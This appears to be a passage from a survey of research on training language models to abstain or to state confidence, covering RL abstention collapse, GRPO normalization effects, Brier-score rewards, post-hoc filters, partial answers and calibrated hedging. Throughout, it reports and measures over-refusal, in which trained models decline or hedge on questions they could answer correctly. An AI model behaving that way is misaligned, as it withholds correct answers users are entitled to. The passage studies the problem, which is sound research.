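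TIAR does estimate the success rate, but its estimate becomes less reliable as the model abstains more, because only attempts count toward it. For a question with a true success rate of 70%, the estimate falls below one half about 6% of the time with eight attempts but 30% of the time with one. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the signal may fluctuate strongly early in training if the model starts out overconfident and inaccurate. AWA-RL smooths its penalty by averaging each batch's excess abstention with earlier values and rounding the result. This reduces noise in the abstention rate but can't correct a poor initial estimate of *p*, and that estimate stays fixed while the model changes.

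Less noisy estimates may not help much. Wei and colleagues tested a version of TruthRL that labelled a question as unknown only if all 256 sampled responses were wrong, and gave abstentions on those questions a reward of +1. With retrieved documents, Llama's correct answers fell from an average of 44.4% to 42.1% over four datasets, while wrong answers stayed at about 19%. They think the labels became outdated as the model learned. The larger reward for abstaining could also have made the model more cautious on other questions.

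Grader errors are harder to dismiss because more samples don't average them out. Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time, but the grader marks one in five correct answers as wrong. The measured success rate is then 48%, and rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer will teach the model to decline a question it should answer.

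## Third view: train confidence and leave abstention to deployment

Some researchers would stop training models to abstain. In training, the model answers every question and reports the estimated probability that its answer is correct. After deployment, a separate program hides answers whose estimates fall below a threshold. The threshold can be set to the break-even point λ/(1 + λ) for any error penalty λ, and changed without retraining.

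This arrangement doesn't prevent false abstentions, because the program will sometimes hide a correct answer. But the hidden answers still exist, so researchers can count false abstentions without a separate forced-answer test.

Che and colleagues make the main argument for this view. They show that a model can learn to decline everything when abstention is one of its choices in training. Arora and colleagues traced such collapses to a shrinking reward gradient. Che and colleagues add that the usual safeguard against drifting too far from the original model shrinks with the gradient.

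### Why the safeguard fails

Suppose a model answers a question with probability *P* and otherwise abstains, where *P* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ) and *v* is a score the model computes. As before, answering earns *m* = *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average, where *p* is the chance that the answer is correct.

Reinforcement learning usually also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, called the KL penalty. Let β be its weight and *v₀* the original model's score. Training then changes *v* in proportion to

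*P*(1 − *P*) × [*m* − β(*v* − *v₀*)].

Inside the brackets, *m* is the effect of the reward, and the other term is the KL penalty, which pulls *v* back toward its original value. Both are multiplied by *P*(1 − *P*), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. That makes both terms about 250 times weaker, so once a model has almost stopped answering, the reward and the KL penalty do almost nothing to make it start again.

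The pull inside the brackets grows as *v* falls, but too slowly to help. If answering loses 2 points on average and β is 0.01, the two terms balance only when *v* is 200 below its starting value, and by then the probability of answering is effectively zero.

The KL penalty does little to discourage total abstention either. For a model that originally answered 88% of the time, the divergence at total abstention is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. Even with β at 0.05, the top of the usual range, the penalty is only about 0.1 points per question. An entropy bonus, which rewards varied behaviour, fails for the same reason. Che and colleagues show that reversing the direction of the KL penalty, which standard training doesn't do, would keep the model answering some of the time, because the reversed penalty grows without limit as *P* approaches zero.

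### Three conditions for collapse

The shrinking factor slows training, but it doesn't by itself make a model decline questions it can answer. If every question had its own independent *v*, answerable questions would move toward being answered and the rest toward abstention, as intended. The collapse that Che and colleagues prove requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average, meaning that the model's average accuracy is below λ/(1 + λ).
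- The questions share a bounded readout. The decision to answer depends on a few shared parameters and a confidence signal with fixed upper and lower limits, so high confidence can raise *v* only so far.
- Abstention is an action that the model can choose during training.

For example, suppose λ is 4.5 and the model has a 25% chance of being right on four-fifths of the questions and a 95% chance on the rest. Answering a hard question loses 3.1 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.7. The average over all questions is a loss of about 2.4 points, so training lowers the shared part of *v*. This makes the model less likely to answer the easy questions too, even though answering them gains points on average.

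The problem is hard to spot in the training curve because average reward rises from −2.4 toward 0 as the model stops answering. Under the theory's assumptions, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is training time. The model can eventually recover by learning which questions have a positive expected reward for answering, but the bounded signal can delay this for a very long time.

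In a simulation at λ = 4.5 with a strong confidence signal, the best possible policy answered 47% of questions. A model with abstention as an action learned to answer none, while one trained to report its confidence answered 44%. At λ = 1, the first condition no longer held because average accuracy was 55%, and neither model collapsed.

### How group normalization erases the penalty

GRPO, the training method TruthRL uses, compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same question and divides the difference by the rewards' standard deviation. Che and colleagues show that this division removes the chosen error penalty when answers are rare.

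Consider a group of *G* responses with one answer, which earns *r*, and *G* − 1 abstentions, which earn 0. The mean reward is *r*/*G* and the standard deviation is |*r*|√(*G* − 1)/*G*. The answer's advantage is therefore

(*r* − *r*/*G*) / (|*r*|√(*G* − 1)/*G*) = ±√(*G* − 1),

with a plus sign for a correct answer and a minus sign for a wrong one. In a group of eight, that is about ±2.6 whether a wrong answer loses 1 point or 9. The average push toward answering is then proportional to 2*p* − 1, as it would be with a penalty of 1, so the break-even point moves to one half.

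At λ = 4.5, answering a question with a 70% chance of success loses 0.65 points on average, yet training encourages the model to answer it when the model rarely does so. Once the model answers more often, the actual penalty again discourages answering. The probability of answering such questions can therefore settle near 1/*G*, which depends on the group size rather than the penalty. By the same formula, a penalty below 1 would cause false abstentions. At λ = 0.25, the break-even chance of success is 20%, but training would still push the model to abstain on a question with a 40% chance.

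Che and colleagues checked these predictions by training a small answer-or-abstain component on top of a frozen model. When answers were rare, changing the penalty had no effect. Raising the group size from 64 to 256 moved the point where the penalty stopped having an effect by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4.

### The collapse in language models

For the main experiments, Che and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B with λ = 4.5. They used a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so group normalization could not cause any collapse. The model got 15% to 35% of its attempts right on each question in 80% of the training set, and at least 90% right on each question in the other 20%. Each response had to start with one of two single-token symbols, one for answering and one for abstaining, so the researchers could read the exact probability that the model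 would answer.

They then tracked 500 held-out questions from the high-accuracy group. The table shows the median probability of answering them. In the control runs, the hard questions no longer contributed to the reward signal, but the KL penalty and random draws stayed the same.

| Run | Before training | Step 10 | Step 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, penalty on all questions | 1.000 | at most 0.008 | at most 0.00002 |
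| 1.5B, control | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 7B, penalty on all questions | 0.555 | near 0 | 1.0 |
| 7B, control | 0.555 | 0.930 | 1.000 |

All three 1.5B runs collapsed within ten steps, but the model still got 94% to 97% of these questions right in the forced-answer tests. Depending on the run, 432 to 461 of the 500 questions passed the strict test for answerable questions at every check. The control runs show that the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones. At the end, the reward gradient was zero and the KL gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the reward gradient in a control run was 108.

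The 7B model, trained only once, also collapsed within ten steps. Its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps and recovered somewhere between steps 6,300 and 7,900. But its mean probability of answering was only 0.65 at the end, so it still declined these questions about 35% of the time. The median doesn't show this because more than half of the questions had recovered almost completely.

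### Does this happen in ordinary abstention training?

These experiments used one family of models, a training mixture designed to meet the first condition, and a forced choice at the first token. Che and colleagues did not test refusals in the model's own words. Their proofs also do not settle the case of an ordinary transformer that uses the same weights to decide and to answer, although the trained Qwen models work this way.

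TruthRL and TIAR reduced wrong answers without a total collapse. Che and colleagues see no contradiction, because both methods use λ = 1, where replacing the penalty with 1 changes nothing. They also suggest that the questions used to train the models may not have met the first condition, particularly when the model had retrieved documents.

Other evidence suggests that the first condition alone does not cause a total collapse in practice. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with TruthRL's rewards on PopQA, without documents. Their figures imply that the original model answered only about 20% of the test questions correctly, so answering everything would have lost 0.6 points per question. If the training questions were similarly hard, the first condition held by a wide margin. Yet the trained model answered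 20% of the questions and got 71% of those right. It declined roughly a third of the questions the original model had answered correctly, which is a high false-abstention rate but far from a collapse.

One possible reason is that this model reasoned before deciding whether to answer, whereas the models that collapsed had to decide at the first token. Reasoning first may separate easy questions from hard ones better than deciding immediately. Gao and colleagues' models came closer to collapse under the same rewards, and did collapse with the smallest batch size.

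The first condition also becomes harder to meet as models improve. When AA-Omniscience appeared in 2025, at least 33 of the more than 36 models on its leaderboard gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. Che and colleagues argue that training with λ = 1 would initially push such models toward abstention if they decline every question on which their confidence falls below a sharp threshold. Claude Fable 5.1 now answers 68% of the questions correctly, so it would gain points by answering everything at λ = 1, but not at λ = 4.5.

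### A score for answers and confidence

The proposed repair removes the option to abstain. The model always answers and reports a confidence *c*, and its score is

α*Y* + 1 − (*Y* − *c*)²,

where *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a stated probability is from the outcome. It is lowest on average when *c* equals the true chance of being correct, *p*. The weight α sets how much correctness itself is worth.

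Training changes *c* in proportion to 2(*p* − *c*), which doesn't shrink when confidence is near zero. If the model gets a question right 90% of the time, the upward push is strongest when it reports 0. This applies when training can adjust the confidence value directly. If the model writes its confidence as text, the update is again scaled by the probability of choosing each number, which can shrink. Che and colleagues expect little harm from this, because language models usually start out overconfident.

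The Brier term is not enough by itself. If the report is accurate, the average score is α*p* + 1 − *p* + *p*², which gives these values:

| Chance of being correct | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 1.16 | 1.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

With α = 0, a model that has a 40% chance of being correct scores 0.76, but it could score 1 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence. With any α above 1, greater accuracy always raises the score. At exactly 1, a small first improvement adds almost nothing. Going from 0% to 5% accuracy adds 0.0025 points, compared with 0.0525 when α is 2.

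Che and colleagues trained the same two models with α = 2 on the same kind of mixture and hid answers with confidence below 0.82. For the 1.5B model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The single 7B run ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

The starting coverage of 47% is for questions that the 1.5B model got right more than 90% of the time, so the threshold at first hid more than half of the model's answers to them. If the final figure covers the same kind of question, the threshold still hid about a fifth of these answers, and the model's ability to report its confidence remained a serious limit. The experiments measured confidence with a linear probe and did not test confidence stated in words.

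### Confidence in words

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained models to state their confidence, using the same score with α = 1. They prove that the best strategy under this score is to give the answer most likely to be correct and report its true probability of being correct. Some other scores that reward honest probabilities lack this property. If the logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome replaced the Brier term, an answer certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, would score 0. That is higher than the average of about −0.19 for an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, stated with 50% confidence.

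They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, and removed some of the necessary documents to create uncertainty. The comparison model's reward depended only on correctness. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

| Training reward | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy | Six other datasets: calibration error | Six other datasets: AUROC |
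|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Confidence training lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on that dataset only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. A separate classifier trained to judge the correctness-only model's answers reached a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets. This was nearly as good as confidence training, but it requires running a second large model. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same reward and adds confidence expressed during the model's reasoning.

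These results are weaker evidence of low false abstention than the calibration figures suggest. A model that was right 62% of the time and always reported 62% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC is more relevant because it measures that separation, and 0.69 is modest. If confidence had bell-shaped distributions of equal width for right and wrong answers, a threshold that hid 80% of the wrong answers would also hide about 56% of the right ones. Damani and colleagues report accuracy and calibration but no false-abstention rates.

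### Train for accuracy, then filter

TAPS, a method from Zhang and colleagues, first trains a model only to answer correctly, then uses any available confidence measure to decide which answers to show. They tested it on closed-book questions with three models of seven or eight billion parameters.

The number of correct answers a filter hides depends heavily on the confidence measure. The table shows estimates for Qwen2.5-7B before accuracy training, calculated from the published results. A question counts as answerable if the model's single answer was correct. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. Semantic entropy measures how much the answer's meaning varies across ten further samples.

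| Confidence measure | TriviaQA, 73% shown | Natural Questions, 51% shown | PopQA, 20% shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 25% | 48% | 87% |
| P(True) | 11% | 26% | 48% |
| Semantic entropy | 6% | 18% | 33% |

The percentages in the rows are false-abstention rates. Hiding answers at random would give rates of about 27%, 49% and 80%, so average token probability was almost useless on two datasets and worse than chance on the third. Semantic entropy was much better, but it still hid a third of the correct answers on PopQA, where the filter showed only one answer in five. It also requires extra samples for every question.

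Accuracy training increased the share of correct answers by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points. At the same coverage, it lowered the error rate in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.55 points on average. It sometimes made confidence measures less informative, especially for Llama 3.1 8B. A linear probe refitted after training stayed more informative, and using that probe, TAPS had an average error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage.

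The clearest advantage of TAPS is control over coverage. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL models with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, coverage varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, it was 79%, 78% and 77%. Wei and colleagues had found that the same rewards had a stronger effect in their experiment with retrieved documents.

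Qwen2.5-7B was trained with a wider range of abstention rewards. At −1, where abstaining and answering wrongly earn the same, the model answered almost everything. At −0.9 its coverage fell sharply, and raising the reward further made little difference. Group normalization would explain this pattern, because when a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, the abstentions get the same advantage for any reward above −1.

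With TAPS, an operator can choose any coverage by moving the threshold. Adding a filter to a model already trained to abstain can only lower coverage, because the filter can hide more answers but can't recover an answer that the model never produced.

### Stopping part way through an answer

A filter that waits for the complete answer wastes computation on long solutions that turn out to be wrong. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network to estimate, from the model's internal state after every token, the chance that the final answer will be correct. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the system stops generating the solution and abstains. The underlying model needs no retraining.

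They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Phi-3-mini solved 16% of the OlympiadBench problems when it attempted them all. When the program stopped 90% of the attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the best alternative that decided before the solution began. But those correct answers covered only 6.4% of all the problems, so the program had stopped about 60% of the attempts that would have been correct, compared with about 79% for the alternative.

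On GSM8K, Phi-3-mini and a Qwen2.5 mathematics model each solved almost 90% of problems. Stopping 10% of attempts raised accuracy on the rest to 92%. That implies a false-abstention rate of only 5% to 6%, but also that roughly 40% to 50% of the stopped attempts would have succeeded. When a model is usually right, even a selective filter can withhold many correct answers for each error it prevents.

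Stopping early can also cause false abstentions that a later decision would avoid, because the model may correct a mistake as it continues. Davidov and colleagues prove that, with a perfect estimate of success, their rule does at least as well as deciding whether to abstain before the solution begins. Proving that it also does at least as well as a check at one fixed later point requires a further assumption, such as that a solution with poor prospects doesn't recover before that point.

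### Why a separate program should apply the threshold

It would be simpler to state the threshold in the prompt and let the model decide, but the models Moon (2026) tested in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* responded to the offer of abstention and hardly at all to the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of openly released models with three to eight billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points.

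Even when Moon gave the models a candidate answer and stated its probability of being correct, they barely followed the threshold when choosing whether to answer or abstain. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Some models do better. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that abstention rose with the stated threshold, and that a one-point rise in confidence offset about a one-point rise in the threshold. But Moon cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

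An external threshold avoids this problem, because raising it can never increase the number of answers shown. It still requires questions with known answers to convert the model's confidence into a realistic probability. When Moon fitted that conversion on the evaluation questions themselves, the external threshold clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 50%. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and tested it on PopQA, the external threshold scored worse than the instruction at a threshold of 75%.

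## Fourth view: replace refusal with stated confidence and partial answers

Suppose someone asks when a little-known engineer was born, and the correct year is 1884. The model gives that year a probability of 60% and the 1880s a probability of 90%. If it replies "I don't know", the person learns nothing, although the model had most of the answer. Some researchers conclude that a model should state its confidence or give a partial answer instead of choosing between a full answer and none. If the model misjudged a question, the user would then lose some detail or certainty, but not the whole answer.

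The model could respond in four ways:

| Response | Example | What the person learns |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I don't know." | Nothing about the date |
| Answer with a probability | "1884, with about 60% confidence." | The correct year, and a warning that it may be wrong |
| Coarser answer | "In the 1880s." | The correct decade |
| Longer answer with doubts marked | "A railway engineer from Leeds, born, I think, in 1884." | Several facts, and which of them is doubtful |

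The third view also depends on confidence, but there a program uses it to hide answers, whereas here the reader sees it.

Only the refusal counts as a false abstention, so the false-abstention rate is unsuitable for comparing these responses. A model that answered "in the past" whenever someone asked for a date would have a rate of zero. Studies of partial answers therefore need other measures, such as how much information an answer contains or what readers do with it.

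### Coarser answers in place of refusals

*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduces GRANOLA QA, a test that accepts correct answers at several levels of detail. If the question is who wrote *The Adding Machine*, the accepted answers are "Elmer Rice", "an American playwright" and "a playwright". The most detailed answer earns 1 point for informativeness, and each less detailed level multiplies the score by a fixed fraction.

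They also proposed DRAG, a way to produce such answers without training. It samples several responses to a question and asks a language model what they have in common. If the samples give three different days in 1958, for example, DRAG outputs "1958". If they share nothing meaningful, it outputs a refusal.

Yona and colleagues compared DRAG with prompts that let the model say "I don't know", using Google's 2023 model PaLM 2-M. Both methods reduced wrong answers from 50% of questions to between 35% and 37%. With an "I don't know" prompt, the model declined about 20% of questions and gave correct but coarse answers to about 5%. With DRAG, it declined 7% and gave correct but coarse answers to 20%.

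By subtraction, however, DRAG recovered none of the exact answers lost with the prompt. Ordinary decoding answered roughly 45% of questions exactly and correctly, compared with 38% to 40% with the prompt and 36% to 38% with DRAG. DRAG is therefore more useful than refusal to someone who wants to know the decade, but it loses about as many correct answers for someone who needs the exact date.

A correct coarse answer may also be a guess. Yona and colleagues point out that a model could guess "Russia" as the birthplace of anyone with a Russian-sounding name. Their test can also credit answers that give no useful information. They classed 6% of a hand-checked sample as uninformative, including the answer "a music label" to a question about which music label represents a singer.

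### Training a model to give less detail

People often fall back on a general description when they don't know the details. Someone who has barely heard of Allan Peiper, for example, might call him "an Australian" or "a cyclist". In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) name this move after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation needs but assert only what they know.

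Srinivas and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in", then replaced the real names with invented ones that rarely or never occur in that text. In models with more than two billion parameters, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activations to tell real names from invented ones, with an AUROC above 0.9. A second classifier could predict whether the model was about to write something specific or general.

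Even so, the models mostly wrote specific completions for invented people. The larger ones also assigned higher probability to specific wrong completions than to general correct ones. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that the models have the information needed to give a more general answer but don't use it, and they suggest training that links the two signals.

Their test may overstate how hard it is for models to fall back on a more general answer. Pythia models only continue text and have not been trained to answer questions helpfully. The general alternatives also included phrases such as "his hometown". Few writers would say that a man was born in his hometown, so a model can assign that completion a low probability without being overconfident.

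Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained models to give less detailed answers when they were less confident. They asked about the births and deaths of 1,640 prominent people, sampled 20 responses to each question, and used the most detailed value that at least 16 responses supported as the training target. If the responses disagreed on the day but agreed on 1879, the target was "1879". The target was "I don't know" only if the responses didn't agree even on the coarsest value.

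To score dates, they measure how far an answer narrows down a period of 1,000 years:

score of a correct answer = log(1,000 / years left open) / log(1,000 × 365).

A correct exact day scores 1, a refusal 0 and any wrong answer −1. The table applies this scoring to the engineer, assuming the model gives the exact day a 10% chance and the century a 99% chance.

| Answer | Score if correct | Break-even point | Chance of being right | Average score |
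|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact day | 1.00 | 50% | 10% | −0.80 |
| Year | 0.54 | 65% | 60% | −0.08 |
| Decade | 0.36 | 74% | 90% | 0.22 |
| Century | 0.18 | 85% | 99% | 0.17 |

The decade is the best answer here. A vague answer needs more confidence than a precise one to be worth giving, because it earns less when right and loses just as much when wrong. Refusing is therefore still sometimes the model's best choice, as it would be if the chances were still 10% for the exact day but 50% for the year, 70% for the decade and 80% for the century.

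Ellinger and Groh trained four models with between 1.2 and 31 billion parameters. Accuracy on dates rose by 9 points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 42 points for LFM2.5-1.2B, the smallest model, with the other two in between. A correct year counts as accurate even when the reference answer is a full date, so a model can raise its accuracy just by giving vaguer answers. The score above is a better test because it rewards detail, and it also rose for all four models.

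To test more strictly whether training teaches a model when to be vague or only to be vague, Ellinger and Groh cut all the untrained models' answers to the same level of detail, such as the year, choosing the level that gave the best test score. In several settings, the three smaller models beat this baseline after training. The researchers do not claim this for the largest model, Gemma 4 31B. On three other sets of questions, though, all four models were more likely to give a coarser answer when the untrained model had been less confident, so they were not vague indiscriminately.

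The method's date and place targets depend on whether responses agree, not on whether they are correct. If a model gives the same wrong birthday in 16 of 20 responses, training therefore reinforces that birthday.

### Confidence judged by a reader's forecasts

A stated probability leaves the decision to the reader. In the opening example, a reader who loses little from an error can use "1884, with about 60% confidence", while a reader with an error penalty of 4.5 can ignore it, because the break-even confidence at that penalty is 82%. This helps only if the probabilities are accurate. A paragraph may also contain many claims, each with its own probability.

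*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) solved the second problem by scoring a reader's predictions instead of the text. A model writes a paragraph on a topic, and the reader uses it to assign a probability to each possible answer to a related question. The model is linguistically calibrated if these probabilities match how often the answers are correct.

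The training has two stages. First, the researchers sampled several paragraphs on the same topic from Llama 2 7B and had a stronger model, Claude 2, merge them into one. A claim that appeared in most of the samples got a high confidence and a rare one got a low confidence. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on these summaries. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

log(probability the reader gives to the correct answer).

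The natural log of the probability that the reader assigns to the correct answer is −0.11 at 90%, −0.51 at 60% and −2.30 at 10%. A small model stood in for the reader during training to save time and money.

The reward also discourages false abstention. If a paragraph names no possible answer, the reader assigns the correct one zero probability, which gives the lowest reward the formula allows. Naming a wrong answer and then rejecting it gives the same reward, so this method avoids the loophole in the previous section's logarithmic score.

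Band and colleagues tested the resulting model on TriviaQA with human readers, whom they told to ignore what they already knew. They trained the comparison model on the same questions but based its reward only on whether its paragraph contained the correct answer.

| Training | Readers' top answer correct | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness | 59.6% | 0.40 |
| Confidence summaries only | 57.4% | 0.16 |
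| Confidence summaries and reader reward | 60.1% | 0.12 |

Readers of the calibrated model found the correct answer as often as readers of the comparison model, and they had a much better idea of when to trust it. Refusal-aware tuning usually helps readers judge when to trust an answer but leaves them with fewer correct answers, as in the CRaFT experiments. However, the measure of how often readers found the correct answer favors hedging, since it counts a correct answer even if the reader gave it a probability of only 20%.

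Calibration was weaker on unfamiliar subjects. With a simulated reader, the error was 0.11 on TriviaQA, 0.21 on science exam questions and 0.34 on biomedical questions. The comparison model had much higher errors of 0.37, 0.44 and 0.62.

The researchers also had the model write short biographies, a task it had not been trained on. Its biography of Rory Byrne, a Formula 1 car designer, gave 75% confidence for some of his employers and 50% for others. It listed his origin as uncertain, either Ireland or Scotland. Byrne is South African, so even this hedge would mislead a reader who assumed one of the two was correct.

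Across 500 biographies, 47% of the calibrated model's claims were correct, compared with 40% for the comparison model. Part of that improvement may come from vaguer claims. Band and colleagues found that even the version without the reader reward was more accurate than the comparison model, which they attribute to its claims being less precise and so easier to get right. Counting correct claims can therefore favor vagueness, as counting correct coarse answers does.

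### Training with a simulated listener

People also judge confidence by tone and detail. An answer with a vivid detail or a personal anecdote sounds more reliable than a bare guess, whether or not it is. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models so that how confident an answer sounds overall better matches whether it is correct.

They sampled ten responses to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions. A second language model, the listener, read each response with the answer itself blanked out and decided from the wording alone whether to accept it. The researchers then ranked the outcomes:

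1. The listener accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one.
2. The listener rejects a correct answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

Preference optimization made responses with better outcomes more likely. The ranking favors caution because it counts accepting a wrong answer as a worse mistake than rejecting a correct one, which resembles a false abstention.

Five human listeners judged answers from Mistral-7B before and after this training, leaving out questions they could answer themselves. Each version gave 37 correct answers, of which the listeners rejected six (16%) before training and seven (19%) after. The number of wrong answers they accepted fell from 32 of 42 to 17 of 41. At least in this small sample, the trained model hedged mainly on answers that were wrong.

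The results with the simulated listener are less reassuring. The table shows the share of correct answers the listener accepted and the share of questions the model didn't answer, usually because it said it didn't know.

| Model | Correct answers accepted: before | Correct answers accepted: after | No answer: before | No answer: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 76% | 55% | 0.8% | 25.3% |
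| Mistral-7B, chat | 58% | 50% | 13.8% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 40% | 37% | 13.2% | 35.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 98% | 83% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 30% | 40% | 12.9% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, chat | 98% | 87% | 2.3% | 4.6% |

For five of the six models, the listener accepted fewer correct answers after training. Hedging can therefore spread to questions the model would get right, just as refusal does.

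Abstention also rose in all six models, although the training data contained no abstentions. A model that learns to sound unsure may also start declining to answer. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the original Mistral model was much less accurate on the questions that the trained one declined, so these abstentions were not random, though the trained model may still have declined some questions it could have answered correctly.

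### Refusals that explain what is missing

A model that declines to answer can still be useful if it explains why. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to explain why it was declining when nobody could answer the question as written. In one example, the question asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*, so a good response declines and points out the missing definition.

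On unanswerable questions, the model earns 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a second model judges its explanation correct. On answerable ones, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1, so declining to answer scores lower than answering wrongly.

To see what this penalty does, let *u* be the chance that a question is unanswerable and *p* the chance that the model would solve it if it is answerable. If the explanation would earn full credit, declining pays when

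*u* > (1 − *u*)(*p* + penalty).

When *p* = 0.5, the model should decline once *u* exceeds 33% with no penalty, 50% with a penalty of 0.5, and 60% with a penalty of 1. Liang and colleagues trained a version with each penalty, and another without unanswerable questions. The figures are percentages of each kind of question.

| Version | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined with correct explanation |
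|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| No penalty | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 | 50.4 |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |

The model declined 36% of the answerable questions without the penalty, compared with 20% under the full penalty. This is some of the most direct support for the second view.

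Liang and colleagues conclude that their method preserves performance on answerable questions, because the final model solved more of them than the original did and declined only slightly more. The version trained without unanswerable questions is a harder baseline. The final model declined 20 percentage points more of the answerable questions than that version did and solved 10 points fewer. If the extra refusals caused the whole loss, about half of them replaced correct answers. These figures only approximate false-abstention rates, because a question counts as answerable if it has an answer, even if this small model can't find it.

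An explanation might also help users catch a false abstention. If a model says it can't answer because *y* is undefined, but the question defines *y*, the user can point this out. But the method rewards explanations only on unanswerable questions, and another language model, not users, judged their quality. It also has less to offer for closed-book questions, because if a model never learned an engineer's birth year, the only missing information it can name is the birth year itself.

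### Does stated confidence track correctness?

Replacing refusals with probabilities achieves little if the same mistake produces both. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives some reason to think it does. Kumaran had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, the models were given their own answers and chose whether to show each one to a user or say "I don't know". They had not been told about this choice when they gave their ratings.

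Confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, although it should predict both about equally well if it measures the chance of being correct. For the four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, the AUROC was typically 0.13 higher for the choice than for correctness. For the four reasoning models, it was typically 0.16 higher, and the AUROC for the choice was the higher of the two in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set.

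Part of this gap could be automatic. If a model withholds every answer below some confidence level, confidence will predict withholding almost perfectly even if it predicts correctness only roughly. Kumaran tested for this in the non-reasoning models by removing whatever the confidence ratings shared with the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, which predicted correctness better than the ratings did. The remainder still predicted whether a model withheld its answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49.

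A model's stated confidence partly reflects how readily it commits to an answer. A model that declines questions too readily may therefore also report too little confidence in its answers. Replacing its refusals with confidence scores would then preserve the excess caution, though the user would at least see the answer.

The finding applies to models as their developers released them, and training can change what the ratings measure. For example, the reward that Damani and colleagues used made stated confidence predict correctness better. Kumaran also stresses that the ratings carry some information about correctness. In the reasoning models, the ratings predicted correctness better than answer probabilities did in four of the seven combinations where both were available.

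### How readers use hedges

Even an accurate hedge can fail if readers misunderstand it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it:

| Phrase before the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I am not confident, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm fairly certain it's" | 64% |
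| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly confident it's" | 72% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |

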